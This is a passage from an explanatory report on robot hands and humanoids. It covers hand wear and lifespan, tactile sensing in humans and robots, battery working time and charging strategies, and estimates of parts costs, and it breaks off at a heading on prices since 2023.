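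Reports from users and sellers are less favorable than the ratings. *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet 时代财经, quotes an industry insider under a pseudonym. He says that linkage hands lasted half a month on average a year earlier and now last two or three months, which is still below industrial standard. He also says that very few makers of tendon-driven or direct-drive hands with many joints dare to claim more than a month. That is consistent with the ratings, since a hand doing 10,000 cycles a day reaches 300,000 in 30 days.

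| Hand | Drive | Reported endurance | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpa Wave | motor at each joint | over 2.5 million cycles | comparison table by Liu and colleagues |
| Wuji Hand | motor at each joint | over 300,000 grasps | its maker, cited by Pei |
| Linkage hands, average | rods | two to three months | unnamed insider in 时代财经 |
| Tesla Optimus hand | cables | six weeks | press report relayed by 时代财经 |
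| ORCA | cables | about 3,500 cycles in 5 hours, no failure | its designers |
| Ruka-v2 | cables | over 5 hours | its designers |

Sharpa's figure of 2.5 million cycles is the outlier. At warehouse pace, the hand would last 250 to 310 days, but Liu and colleagues, citing third-party reports, put its price at about US$50,000. An independent test at a stated load would be very useful because it would show whether an industrial hand can already be bought.

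The laboratory tests are much shorter. The *ORCA* paper of 2026 describes a test that opened and closed an ORCA hand through its full range for five hours, or 3,500 cycles, and would have stopped if any motor went above 70 °C. None did, and nothing broke. But the paper mentions no object in the hand, so the motors probably had little to push against. The 3,500 cycles equal less than half a day of warehouse work, and the earlier run of 10,000 cycles equals about one day. Tests that end without a failure give only a minimum life, so the hand could last far longer. The paper is aimed at laboratories, where an easily repaired hand that runs for an afternoon is already useful.

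Wear is a worse problem in hands than in grippers. A gripper has a few cheap, visible parts that wear out, such as its pads, while a hand packs many motors, cables and sensors into a small space, where a worn part is harder to find and replace. Quick repairs can make up for some of this. On the CRAFT hand, for example, a user can swap a whole finger by pulling out a few pins, without rewiring the cables.

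### Six weeks for an Optimus hand

时代财经 cites a report by the Chinese publication LatePost that Tesla's Optimus hands lasted only six weeks while the robots trained to sort parcels, and that each hand cost more than $6,000. Replacing the hands and other parts that wear out reportedly cost nearly $100,000 a year for each working robot.

These numbers don't quite fit together. Replacing two $6,000 hands every six weeks would cost about $104,000 a year, more than the reported total even before counting other parts. Perhaps the robots didn't run all year, or one hand wore out faster than the other. The figures come from a press report rather than from Tesla, and they describe hands used in earlier training, so the V3 hand may do better.

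Even if the hand lasts only six weeks, it isn't necessarily worse than its rivals. At 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, it would make 336,000 to 420,000 grasps in that time, which is within the range leading makers claim, and cost less than two cents per grasp. If the robots in training worked at a tenth of that pace, the hand would have failed after about 40,000 grasps at 14 to 18 cents each, which would be far too expensive for sorting parcels. The report gives the hand's life in weeks but not in parcels, so either case is possible.

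Figure found that the forearm failed more often than any other part of its robots at a BMW factory. Moving motors out of the hand and into the forearm can therefore move breakdowns there too.

### Atlas gives up a finger

Boston Dynamics designed the four-fingered Atlas hand of October 2026 around these problems. Its first gripper for the electric Atlas tended to fail in extended use, according to Popular Science, and the company meant the second to be "rugged and reliable". The new hand has 13 motors, four in the thumb and three in each of the other fingers, which is still seven to nine fewer than the leading humanlike hands have.

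A hand with fewer motors can use larger ones. If 13 motors share a fixed volume instead of 20, each gets 54% more volume, and by the 3.5-power rule it can sustain about 65% more torque. Leaving out the little finger's three motors alone accounts for about 27% more torque. Making every part of the hand 10% larger also raises the sustained torque by about 40%. The Atlas hand is slightly larger than an average human hand and, according to Infobae, stronger on average. Real motors sit at particular joints and can't share space so freely, so these figures only indicate the possible gain.

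Boston Dynamics put the motors of Atlas's hand in the joints, so there are no long cables to stretch or snap, as KultureGeek's *Boston Dynamics redessine la main d'Atlas* points out. Heat is the usual weakness of this design, and the company has tried to reduce it by using fewer, bigger motors. Stronger motors also need less gearing, so the joints can give way when the hand hits something.

Having fewer parts also means fewer things can fail, but the benefit is modest. If each joint had a 99% chance of lasting a month, a hand with 20 joints would last the month 82% of the time, one with 16 joints 85%, and one with 13 joints 88%. Easy repair probably matters more. Фокин (2026), in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*, writes that each actuator is a replaceable module built into its joint, and Metro Libre's *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* quotes the company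 as saying that it uses a single type of actuator throughout. A factory could therefore stock one kind of spare and replace a failed joint without sending the hand away.

Boston Dynamics gave up some slenderness, which will matter in tight gaps, and a close match to recordings of people's five-fingered hands, but it seems to have lost little skill. Atlas can roll two golf balls around in one hand by itself, according to Mynet's *Boston Dynamics, Atlas’ın yeni ellerini tanıttı*. A simpler hand with seven motors would not be expected to do this.

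The hand's strength and toughness are less certain than its design logic. The hand can carry more than 45 kg, the same as its predecessor, but the structure of curled fingers bears part of a hanging load, so this figure is weak evidence of how hard a fingertip can press or for how long. The launch reports give no cycle life. Mynet reports that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans to use Atlas to sort parts at its Georgia plant from 2028, so figures from daily factory use may be two years away.

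## How much dexterity depends on touch

The controller of even a strong, durable hand needs information about what the fingers are touching. Brooks thinks this is the main thing missing from today's humanoids, and part of his evidence is that people become clumsy when they can't feel. How clumsy they become depends heavily on the task, and the same seems to be true of robots.

### What the skin of the hand senses

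The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, according to Khamis (2023), in *Evolving humanoid robotic dexterity from toddler to adult*. Khamis co-founded Contactile, which makes touch sensors for robots. Four kinds of nerve fibre carry the receptors' signals to the brain.

| Nerve fibre | Where it ends | What makes it fire |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting, type I | Meissner endings, near the surface | skin changing shape, at about 5–50 Hz; steady pressure has no effect |
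| Slow-adapting, type I | Merkel endings, near the surface | steady or slowly changing pressure, especially at edges |
| Fast-adapting, type II | Pacinian endings, deeper | vibration at about 40–400 Hz, including from the far end of a held tool |
| Slow-adapting, type II | Ruffini-like endings, deeper | steady force and sideways stretching of the skin |

Each square centimetre of fingertip has about 140 fast-adapting and 70 slow-adapting fibres of type I, or roughly one every 0.7 mm.

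Roland Johansson, a physiologist at Umeå University in Sweden, and his colleagues recorded signals from single nerve fibres in people's arms as they lifted objects, and also measured how hard people grip. As with a gripper's jaws, friction sets the minimum force. For a 300 g glass and a coefficient of friction μ of 0.5, each finger must press with about 2.9 N. People normally press only 10 to 40% harder than the minimum, or 3.2 to 4.1 N for this glass. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.25, the minimum doubles to 5.9 N. People start to tighten their grip about a tenth of a second after touching the wet glass.

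A tenth of a second is too slow to save a glass that has already slipped free, because it would have fallen 5 cm by then. People therefore have to sense that their grip is failing before the glass comes free. Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues (2021), in *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, slid a transparent surface across people's fingertips while filming the skin through it and recording from the nerves. All the nerve fibres they tested responded to slip. Parts of the skin begin to slide before the rest does. *Dexterous manipulation*, a 2024 study of finger forces, cites evidence that the fibres together signal how secure a grip is before the object moves.

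People also predict what they are about to feel. In one of Johansson's experiments, people who expected an 800 g object lifted one that weighed 200 g. The vibration-sensitive fibres signalled that it had left the table too early, and people corrected the lift about a tenth of a second later, after the object had risen too far. When people expected 400 g and got 800 g, the signal didn't arrive on time, and they pushed up harder in small increments until it did. They used touch here mainly to detect that a stage of the lift had ended or gone wrong. This fits Brooks's suspicion that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

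### Numb fingers

The film of the woman lighting a match, which Brooks relies on, came from Johansson's laboratory. Brooks says she took four times as long with numbed fingertips. But in Penn Today's *Q&A with Katherine Kuchenbecker*, Kuchenbecker, an engineer who works on touch, recalls 45 seconds of failed attempts at a task that normally takes a few seconds, which is closer to ten times as long. Both agree that she eventually lit the match.

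Numb fingers are less of a handicap with ordinary objects. People with anaesthetised fingertips can usually still pick up and move a stable object, but they grip it harder. *Role of Tactile Noise in the Control of Digit Normal Force* tested a milder loss of touch by covering one to three fingertips with rubber thimbles. The covered fingers pressed harder, while the bare ones pressed as before, except for the thumb, which had to balance the force of the other fingers. Each finger's safety margin against slipping apparently depends on what that finger can feel.

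Squeezing harder doesn't work when the object is unstable, such as a slender spring that buckles as the fingers compress it. Numbness also weakens grip. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people with some numbed digits had a weaker maximum grip, and even the digits that could still feel produced less force.

A robot without touch can also squeeze harder than necessary, if the object can withstand the extra force. A robot that always grips the 300 g glass with 8 N will hold it wet or dry without breaking it. A ripe raspberry leaves much less room for error. The match is difficult because the fingers must hold it firmly enough to strike it and loosely enough to turn it. So touch should matter most for fragile objects, slippery objects of unknown weight, and objects that have to move within the grip.

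### How robot sensors measure contact

Resistive skins are the cheapest common type. A thin sheet of rubber or similar material filled with conductive particles lies between two sets of electrode strips that cross at right angles. Pressing on a crossing squeezes the particles together, which lowers the resistance there. The electronics apply a voltage to one strip at a time and measure the current that reaches each crossing strip, so 16 strips in each direction give 256 taxels with 32 wires. Pei calls these skins the mainstream choice for mass production. They usually measure only pressure, not sideways force, and the sheet recovers slowly, so the same force can give a different reading after a long squeeze.

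Capacitive sensors use two small metal plates with a soft insulator between them. The charge they store at a given voltage is proportional to

*C* = ε*A* / *d*

where *A* is the area of the plates, *d* the gap between them and ε a property of the insulator. If a press squeezes a 0.5 mm gap by 0.05 mm, *C* rises by about 11%. The electronics can detect much smaller changes than that, but moisture or a nearby piece of metal can also change the reading.

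A magnetic skin contains small magnets or magnetic particles in soft rubber, and a chip underneath measures the field in three directions. The field of a small magnet falls with the cube of distance, so pushing one from 3 mm to 2.7 mm above the chip strengthens the field by about 37%. The sensor can also measure sideways force, which shifts the magnet and changes the field's direction. Steel objects and the hand's own motors can disturb the measurements.

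The most detailed touch sensors use a camera to view the back of a soft pad. The best-known design, GelSight, came from MIT. Its clear rubber pad has a thin reflective coating on the outside, and small lights of different colours shine on the coating from different sides. When a key presses into the pad, the parts of the coating that tilt towards the red light look redder to the camera, and the same happens with the other colours. Software converts each pixel's colour into a slope, using a table that engineers make by pressing a ball of known size into the pad. It then adds up the slopes to get a height map of the key's surface. Dots printed on the pad show sideways stretching, and a trained network can estimate the force from the whole image.

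Some sensors of this kind pick up far finer detail than skin does. The Digit 360 fingertip has about 8.3 million taxels by Pei's account and can resolve features 0.007 mm across, a hundredth of the spacing between nerve fibres in a fingertip. It also senses heat, smells and vibration up to 10 kHz. *Tactile Sensors* (2026), from the chipmaker Analog Devices, claims five times the resolution of a human fingertip for the company's own prototypes.

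Speed is a bigger problem for plain cameras. To follow a vibration, a sensor has to take at least two readings per cycle, so matching the skin's upper range of 400 Hz takes 800 readings a second. An ordinary 60-frame camera can follow vibrations only up to 30 Hz, so it records the pad stretching but misses the faint vibration of an object starting to slide. Cameras also need room behind the pad and a nearly flat surface, so most hands have them only in the fingertips, if at all. One exception is F-TAC, a research hand with 0.1 mm resolution over 70% of its surface.

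Touch sensors vary widely in price. The magnets in eFlesh, a 3D-printed magnetic sensor, cost less than US$5, while *Data-Driven Optimization of Tactile Sensor Configurations for Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of the commercial magnetic skin uSkin at about US$5,000 per hand.

Soft pads wear out from repeated rubbing and impact. At warehouse pace, a hand's fingertips would make a million contacts in about 100 to 125 days, so a pad that lasted a million contacts would need replacing roughly three times a year. Analog Devices lists durability and cost among the unsolved design challenges but gives no lifetime for any sensor. Some magnetic skins keep the rubber separate from the electronics so that a worn pad is cheap to replace.

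### What policies lose without touch

Researchers can measure how much touch helps a robot by training one policy with touch and another without it on the same task. Pei collects several such results from 2024 to 2026, mostly without trial counts.

| System | Task | Reported effect of touch |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | plugging in a part with several pins, to under a millimetre | 53% better than policies without touch |
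| eFlesh | contact-heavy tasks | 40% better than vision alone |
| TacVLA | picking objects out of a box | 60% better than baselines |
| PTLD | rotating an object in the hand | 182% better than joint sensors alone |
| OmniVTLA | picking up and placing objects with a robot hand | 100% success, 6.2% above the baseline |

The gains from touch are largest where the fingers hide the contact or the object moves within the hand, while ordinary picking and placing barely benefits. OmniVTLA's baseline must already have succeeded at about 94% of its attempts, and the gain from touch is about the size of two failures in 32 attempts. Even the large gains should be read with care, because the size of a percentage improvement depends on how poor the baseline was. Pei couldn't determine whether TacVLA's 60% means percentage points or a relative gain. Teams that build tactile sensors or policies also have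 little reason to publish a task on which touch made no difference.

The F-TAC study included 600 trials on a real hand, more than most, and the version with touch did significantly better. NeuralFeels, another system in Pei's survey, combined touch and vision to track an object's position in the hand. When the object was heavily blocked from view, tracking was up to 94% better than with vision alone. If touch mostly helps by replacing a blocked view, an extra camera might sometimes do the same job.

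Guo and colleagues tested how many touch sensors a robot hand needs by training policies to turn a block, an egg or a pen to a target position with a simulated Shadow Hand. The hand started with 92 sensors, which detected only whether something was touching them, and the researchers removed or merged these in steps. Thirty sensors on the backs of the fingers almost never touched anything, neighbouring sensors on the fingers were active together more than 90% of the time, and those at the finger joints were rarely active. With the remaining 21 sensors, the policy kept 93.1% of its performance on the block task.

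Touch helped, but most of the policy's performance didn't depend on it. With no touch sensors, the policy kept 67.3% of the success rate it had with the full set. The best policies succeeded in only 30 to 50% of attempts at turning the block. If the full set gave 50% success, for example, 21 sensors would give about 47% and no sensors about 34%.

Removing more sensors lowered performance further. Fourteen sensors kept 89.7% of the score achieved with all 92, but five kept only 69.6%, hardly more than with no sensors. Touch mattered much less on the easier egg task, where a set of sensors that the researchers had judged useless still reached 90% of the full score. On the pen task, one reduced set scored 108.8% of the full score.

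Some sensors seemed to make the policy worse, especially the four on the middle finger. The researchers suggest that a long central finger touches the object at moments that have little to do with the task, so the network has to learn to ignore those signals. This is plausible, but their ranking of individual sensors is weakly supported. They estimated 21 weights from the results of 22 sensor layouts, which is barely enough data even if training results didn't vary by chance. When they tested the ranking on two other simulated hands, the Allegro and the LEAP, the 14 top-ranked sensors kept about 95% of the score of all 21. Removing touch completely lowered the score on those hands by only 12 to 18%.

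The study was done entirely in simulation with yes-or-no contact signals, so it can't show whether finer sensing would have helped. Other researchers found that yes-or-no contact over the palm and fingers is enough for a real hand to rotate objects without vision. Plugging in a connector with several pins needs more precision, because a position error of less than a millimetre can keep it from going in.

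Touch alone isn't enough for a good policy either, at least when the policy is trained in simulation. A LEAP Hand that learned in simulation to grasp by touch succeeded only 27% of the time across 20 real objects. It is still hard to simulate how a soft pad deforms, which makes it harder to train a hand to use good sensors.

### Working without touch

Holson, whom Brooks quotes, explained why folding laundry suits robots that can't feel. The robot needs only to pinch, lift and let go, it can see how well it is holding the cloth, and errors of 1 to 3 cm don't matter. Physical Intelligence's results showed that vision is also enough for some harder tasks.

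A hand can also get some contact information from its joints and motors. According to Pei, the DexHand 021 estimates force this way with errors below 0.2 N. That is precise enough for the glass, but the error could be up to five times the grip force a raspberry needs. Another research design puts springs in the finger cables and uses their stretch to estimate when contact happens and how stiff the object is, without a tactile sensor or a camera. These methods measure the total push on a finger, so they can't easily tell a touch at the tip from one further back, or detect an edge.

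With the da Vinci robot, which US regulators cleared for general surgery in 2000, a surgeon sits at a console and moves small instruments inside the patient while watching a magnified three-dimensional picture. For more than two decades, the system gave surgeons almost no feeling of the force at the instrument tips. They still carried out millions of operations with it, judging how hard they were pulling by how far the tissue stretched or how tight a thread looked.

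This is strong evidence that vision can replace touch in delicate work, but the conditions were unusually good. Unlike a robot reaching into a bag, the surgeon has a magnified view of tissue that visibly deforms and years of training in interpreting it, often including operations with their own hands.

The da Vinci 5 surgical robot, which US regulators cleared in 2024, can be fitted with instruments that measure force near the tip. The harder an instrument pulls on tissue, the harder the surgeon's hand controls push back. Intuitive, the maker, says that surgeons in its preclinical tests put up to 43% less force on tissue with this feedback. Surgeons could operate without it, but they evidently pulled harder than they had to, as people with numb or covered fingertips do. Lower force should mean less damage, but clinical trials are needed to show whether patients recover better.

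### Amazon's Vulcan

Amazon built its warehouse robot Vulcan around force sensing. Amazon's warehouses store products in tall fabric shelves divided into small compartments, each packed with several items. Adding another item means pushing the others aside, and a camera can't show how hard the tool is pressing. Vulcan's stowing arm makes room with a flat blade, then two paddles hold the new item and feed it in with small conveyor belts, while sensors measure the force of contact. The arm that takes items out uses a camera and a suction cup.

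When Amazon announced Vulcan in May 2025, it said the robot could handle about three quarters of the types of items it stocks, at speeds comparable to those of its employees. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much force sensing contributed compared with better cameras and planning. Vulcan measures force at its tools and doesn't map pressure in detail across a skin, so its success is weak support for covering a hand in taxels. It is better evidence for Bicchi's view that a simple end effector with some sense of contact can do a lot. Putting the force sensor behind the tool, away from the objects, also avoids most of the wear that destroys soft pads.

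### Why touch recordings don't transfer

Touch sensors lack the common format that lets a vision network learn from photographs taken by different cameras. The same grasp might produce a small colour picture from a GelSight fingertip, three magnetic readings for each sensing point on a magnetic skin, and a list of ones and zeros from Guo's simulated hand. The number and position of the sensing points also differ.

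Even if two hands had identical electronics, their readings would differ because the fingers change what they measure. When a rounded fingertip of radius *R* presses on a flat surface with force *F*, the radius of the contact patch is roughly

*a* = (3*FR* / 4*E*)^(1/3)

where *E* is the stiffness of the pad. With *R* = 8 mm, *F* = 2 N and a soft pad (*E* = 0.2 N/mm²), the patch covers about 48 mm², or 12 taxels if each covers 4 mm². A pad ten times as stiff makes a patch of only about 10 mm², which covers two or three. A policy that has learned to recognise a secure grip by a dozen active taxels would think the stiffer hand was about to drop the object.

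Two copies of the same sensor can also give different readings. Pei reports that AnySkin, a magnetic skin, was the first sensor to let a policy trained on one copy work on another without calibration. Before that, replacing a worn pad could mean collecting new data.

Researchers have found partial remedies. T3 gives each type of sensor its own small network, which translates the readings into a shared form for a larger network to process. It was trained on more than three million samples from 13 sensors. FTP-1 extended the idea to about 3,000 hours of data from 21 sensors, and beat its baselines by 17.2% on familiar sensor set-ups and 31% on two that it hadn't trained on. UniTacHand projects readings from a sensor glove and a robot hand onto the same flat map of a human hand's surface. With ten minutes of matched recordings, policies trained on the glove data ran on the robot. TactAlign doesn't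 need matched recordings, and its robot screwed in a light bulb after training on human data. Without the alignment step, its average success rate fell to 28%.

Pei still advises using the same sensor for recording and on the robot. Anyone who wants to train on human touch at large scale therefore has to choose a sensor before knowing which one future hands will use. Brooks's complaint that nobody can record and replay touch is less true than it was, because several groups now record it, but few of the recordings are useful to anyone else.

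A small amount of touch data may, however, make video more useful. In one project that Pei describes, researchers added sensor-glove readings to the training data of a model that predicts what happens next in first-person video. The model had been underestimating hand movement by 23%, and the error fell to 9% with the added readings. The benefit remained when the model ran on video without touch readings, so companies with large collections of camera footage might need touch data for only part of it.

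## Batteries and working time

Battery life limits only robots that move around. Arms bolted to a factory floor draw power from the mains, as do many of the laboratory arms that researchers use to train policies. Wheeled warehouse robots, robot dogs and humanoids run on batteries. Humanoids have the least room for a battery, because it has to fit inside a human-sized body that balances on two legs. GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands* puts the running time of recent models at two to four hours per charge.

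The basic sum is simple:

working time = usable energy / average power

In *Stay Seated*, Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026) found that a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, drew 111 W from its battery while standing still. The battery holds 421 watt-hours, so the robot could stand for about 3.8 hours. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the battery drains completely, and it rests on a single 60-second trial. In *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026) recorded 135 W at rest on a G1 with a robot hand on one arm, which would cut the time to 3.1 hours.

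For other humanoids, average power has to be calculated from the advertised running time. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives the company's claims for its Figure 03, and New Equipment Digest's *Digit* lists Agility Robotics' claims for an early version of its warehouse humanoid. The figures for 1X's home robot NEO and Unitree's H1 come from Humanoid Hub, an unofficial listing.

| Humanoid | Battery | Running time | Implied average power | Basis |
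|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, standing | 421 Wh | 3.8 h | 111 W | power measured by Yanagida and colleagues |
| 1X NEO | 842 Wh | 4 h | 210 W | listed by Humanoid Hub |
| Unitree H1 | 864 Wh | 1.5–2 h | 430–580 W | listed by Humanoid Hub |
| Early Digit, light work | 1,000 Wh | 3 h | 330 W | maker's claim |
| Early Digit, heavy work | 1,000 Wh | 1.5 h | 670 W | maker's claim |
| Figure 03 | 2,300 Wh | 5 h | 460 W | maker's claim |

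Figure says its robot runs for five hours "at peak performance", but it doesn't say what the robot is doing during that time. According to press reports, Tesla's second-generation Optimus has a battery of the same size but does only about two hours of active work, which implies an average power of about 1,150 W. Either Tesla's robot uses two and a half times as much power, or the two runtimes are for very different work.

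### The weight of a longer day

At 250 Wh per kilogram, 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of battery cells weigh 8 kg. Doubling the energy adds another 8 kg of cells, plus casing and cooling, and the legs use more power to carry the extra weight.

Suppose a 60 kg humanoid uses 500 W, of which 100 W runs the electronics and 400 W rises in proportion to its weight. A 2 kWh battery runs it for four hours. Doubling the battery to 4 kWh adds 8 kg and raises power use to about 553 W, so the robot runs for 7.2 hours instead of eight. Running for eight hours would take about 10 kg more cells than the original battery has. That is a third of the 30 kg that Boston Dynamics says the much larger Atlas can carry for sustained periods, so a robot built for a full shift on one charge would give up a good deal of its payload.

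### Where the power goes

*X2-N* (2026) describes a 30.7 kg humanoid that can walk on its feet or roll on wheels. It drew 74 W standing still and between 128 and 173 W walking, depending on speed. At the walking speed that drew the least power, more than half of that power was what the robot already used to stand.

The designers attribute the 74 W to the computer, communications and motor electronics, since the joints delivered less than half a watt of mechanical power. But some of it may be heat in the motors, because mechanical power is torque multiplied by speed, and is close to zero when a joint exerts torque without moving.

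Heavy lifting roughly doubles a robot's average power draw. Boston Dynamics (2026) gives Atlas's battery life as four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and heavy work also halves the early Digit's working time. Hardly any of the extra power goes into raising the load. Lifting 18 kg by one metre takes 177 joules, so doing it every ten seconds takes 18 W, while Digit's heavy work uses about 330 W extra. The rest presumably goes into moving the robot's own body, friction and motor heat.

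The power used for computing is the hardest part to separate, because makers rarely publish it. Nvidia rates its Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoids, at 40 to 130 W. Adding one at full power to the G1's 111 W would cut that robot's standing time from 3.8 hours to about 1.7. The same computer would reduce working time much less on a robot that already uses 500 W. So the larger policies that the learning-first camp wants do shorten working time, especially on small robots.

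### Why holding still costs power

A table holds up a box without using any energy. A motor has to keep drawing current, which heats its windings even when the joint is still. The electrical power going into it is

*P* = *I*²*R* + torque × speed

When the joint is still, only the heating term *I*²*R* remains, and it rises with the square of the load.

Deniz and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the G1's arm. For the elbow, the heating term was 0.39 W per (N·m)². Holding a 1 kg weight 30 cm from the elbow takes 2.9 N·m, which would use about 3.4 W, and a 2 kg weight would use four times as much. These estimates are rough because they ignore the weight of the forearm and extend a formula fitted to movements without a load. In the team's test movements, heat in the windings made up 42% of the predicted power and useful mechanical work made up 10%, while most of the rest was friction.

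Legs have the same problem. The X2-N robot used 12 to 18 W more when it rolled with bent knees than with straight ones, because straight legs carry weight through their structure. Yanagida and colleagues sat their G1 on an office chair, which lowered its power use from 111 W to 101 W and would let it run about 22 minutes longer on a charge. They ran only one trial per posture and don't claim a general saving.

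Higher gear ratios would reduce this heat, but the low gear ratios that make legged robots quick and resistant to impacts also mean they use a lot of power just to stand.

Better control can reduce the energy used in walking. *ECO* (2026) trained a walking policy under a fixed limit on energy use and ran it on BRUCE, a small research humanoid. The robot's motors used about 2.3 times less power than with ordinary reinforcement learning and about six times less than with a controller based on equations, at similar but not identical speeds. Even if the 2.3-fold saving carried over to X2-N's robot, it would apply only to the 99 W that walking at 1 m/s adds to standing. Total power would fall from 173 W to about 117 W, and the robot would walk for about 50% longer on one charge.

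### Keeping one post covered

Factories care less about the length of a charge than about how many robots it takes to keep a post filled. If a robot runs for a time *T* and then spends a time *C* charging, a continuous post needs

robots per post = (*T* + *C*) / *T*

The table applies this to the makers' figures. Figure's charger supplies 2 kW, so a full charge takes at least 1.15 hours.

| Robot and method | Works for | Off work for | Robots per post | Robots for 20 posts |
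|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, heavy lifting, charging | 2 h | 1.5 h | 1.75 | 35 |
| Digit 4, charging | twice its charging time | – | 1.5 | 30 |
| Atlas, ordinary work, charging | 4 h | 1.5 h | 1.38 | 28 |
| Figure 03, charging | 5 h | 1.15 h | 1.23 | 25 |
| Digit 5, fast charging | 90 min | 9 min | 1.1 | 22 |
| Atlas, heavy lifting, swapping batteries | 2 h | 3 min | 1.03 | 21 |

In every row of the table, a single post needs two robots unless its owner accepts gaps in coverage. With twenty posts, the robots can charge in turns, so the fractions in the table affect how many are needed. Real numbers would be a little higher, because the table leaves out breakdowns and the walk to the charger.

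Swapping batteries nearly removes the problem. Infobae's *El robot humanoide que no necesita humanos* (2026) reports that Atlas can now walk to a station, change its own battery in under three minutes and return to work. Two packs are enough for one robot doing heavy lifting, since one charges in an hour and a half while the other runs for two hours. But together the packs would be charged nearly twelve times a day, so if each lasted 1,000 full charges (a typical order of magnitude for lithium-ion cells), both would need replacing after about six months.

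The Chinese company UBTech had earlier shown its Walker S2 changing its own battery. Fox News' *Humanoid robot swaps its own battery to work 24/7* says each of the robot's two batteries lasts two hours walking or four hours standing, while Futurism's *Wild Video Shows Robot Changing Its Own Battery* gives the same times for the whole robot, so the true figure is uncertain by a factor of two. Changing a battery is itself a handling task, and in that demonstration the robot had battery-gripping tools in place of hands, according to New Atlas' *Humanoid robot swaps out its own batteries for 24/7 operation*.

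Agility has chosen fast charging instead. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, Digit 5 will run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge and work more than 20 hours a day. Those running and charging times would allow nearly 22 hours. Fakti.bg's *The Digit 5 humanoid robot can work for more than 20 hours* says that the capacity of the robot's Nyobolt battery is secret. If it held 1 kWh, as the early Digit's did, the charger would have to supply almost 7 kW, more than three times as much as Figure's. Customers do not have Digit 5 yet. In August, Ticong (2026) reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that the first units would ship in December 2026, but Agility now promises early access in the first half of 2027.

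Wheels are an older way to extend working time. At 1 m/s, X2-N's robot used 111 W rolling on straight legs and 173 W walking. A wheeled base can also carry a heavy battery close to the floor, where it helps keep the robot upright. Boston Dynamics advertises that Stretch, its wheeled trailer unloader, can work a full shift on one charge. Legs offer little benefit for the extra energy they use in a warehouse with flat floors.

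Some jobs also leave the robot time to charge. One Digit at a factory in South Carolina feeds machine parts to an industrial washer, and Agility told Humanoid Daily that the robot can deliver parts faster than the washer can clean them.

### Better cells

Sony's first commercial lithium-ion cells, in 1991, stored about 80 Wh per kilogram. The best cells in today's humanoids store 280 to 300, so the average gain has been a little under 4% a year. At that rate the energy per kilogram doubles about every 19 years, but this chemistry is probably close to its practical limit.

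Figure claims a much faster improvement, with 94% more energy density over three generations of its battery. Much of that must come from packaging. The first version used bulky modules in a backpack, while the latest sits inside the torso and its casing forms part of the robot's structure. Such savings are limited, because a pack cannot store more energy per kilogram than its cells.

Solid-state cells replace the liquid between a battery's electrodes with a solid, which can allow a lighter electrode. The Chinese carmaker Nio has offered a pack with partly solid cells of about 360 Wh per kilogram since 2024. XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, announced in November 2025 that its humanoid Iron would use a fully solid-state battery, but Toyota and Samsung SDI were then planning to start making fully solid cells in 2027 or later. So far the technology has added little to robots' working time. Even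 at 360 Wh per kilogram, a robot that now runs for five hours on 290 Wh per kilogram cells would run for a little over six, a smaller gain than a factory gets from spare batteries.

### Hours, cost and hands

Batteries don't explain why robots handle objects badly. Laboratory arms that run on mains power also struggle to fasten buttons and peel fruit. At most, the battery has an indirect effect, because its weight and the computer's power use limit how heavy and powerful the hands and arms can be.

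In factories and warehouses, batteries mainly add cost, because owners can buy spare packs, charging stations or a few extra robots. A human worker covers only about 40 of the week's 168 hours anyway. Batteries do limit working hours where nobody can put a charger nearby, such as on a farm or at the scene of a disaster, and for small robots that run large policies on board.

Longer working days also wear hands out faster. A hand that lasts fourteen months in a robot working 12 hours a day would last only about eight months if the robot worked at the same pace for 20 hours a day, the minimum Agility promises for Digit 5.

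## Cost, suppliers and production rates

A company whose robots wear out their hands within months has to pay for replacements and find a supplier that can make enough of them. Humanoid makers have the same problems with many other parts, because few of those parts had a mass market before humanoids needed them.

### What a humanoid costs

GGII, a research firm that tracks the Chinese robot industry, estimates that hands make up 20 to 25% of a humanoid's cost. 时代财经 notes that this is more than the engine's share of a petrol car's cost. GGII puts the cheapest mainstream hands at about 20,000 yuan (US$2,800) each. At that share, a robot with a 40,000-yuan pair would cost 160,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $22,000 to $28,000. The same calculation with Tesla's hands, at just over $6,000 each, gives at least $48,000.

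In 2025 Bank of America's analysts estimated that the parts for a humanoid cost about $35,000 if most came from China. Morgan Stanley's estimate for the second-generation Optimus was about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Robot makers keep their parts costs private, and the estimates come from banks that write for investors and from GGII, which sells research to the industry. The estimates that assume Chinese parts differ by a factor of about two, partly because the robots differ in size and quality. Avoiding Chinese suppliers makes a larger difference, nearly tripling Morgan Stanley's estimate for the same robot.

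This rough cost breakdown uses Nvidia's bulk price for its Jetson Thor computer and hand and touch-sensor prices from 时代财经. The other unit prices are assumptions. For the body actuators, $300 is what Katz paid for parts, and $1,000 allows for a stronger joint with a precision screw.

| Part | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 actuators in arms, legs and body | $8,400 | $28,000 | $300–1,000 each |
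| Two linkage hands | $5,600 | $14,000 | 20,000–50,000 yuan each |
| Pressure-sensing film for both hands | $840 | $1,400 | 3,000–5,000 yuan per hand |
| Computer | $3,000 | $3,000 | one module |
| Battery, 2.3 kWh | $700 | $700 | $300 per kWh |
| Total | about $18,500 | about $47,000 | |

The hands make up 30% of the total at both ends of the range. The list leaves out the frame, cameras, wiring and assembly, and including them would lower that share towards GGII's figure. The battery costs little compared with the other parts, even at nearly three times what carmakers pay per kilowatt-hour. The actuators in the arms, legs and body are the largest item, and their cost is the least certain. A robot on wheels with two £400 pincers would save much of that cost and most of the cost of the hands, which helps explain why companies like Kinisi start with that design.

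### Prices since 2023

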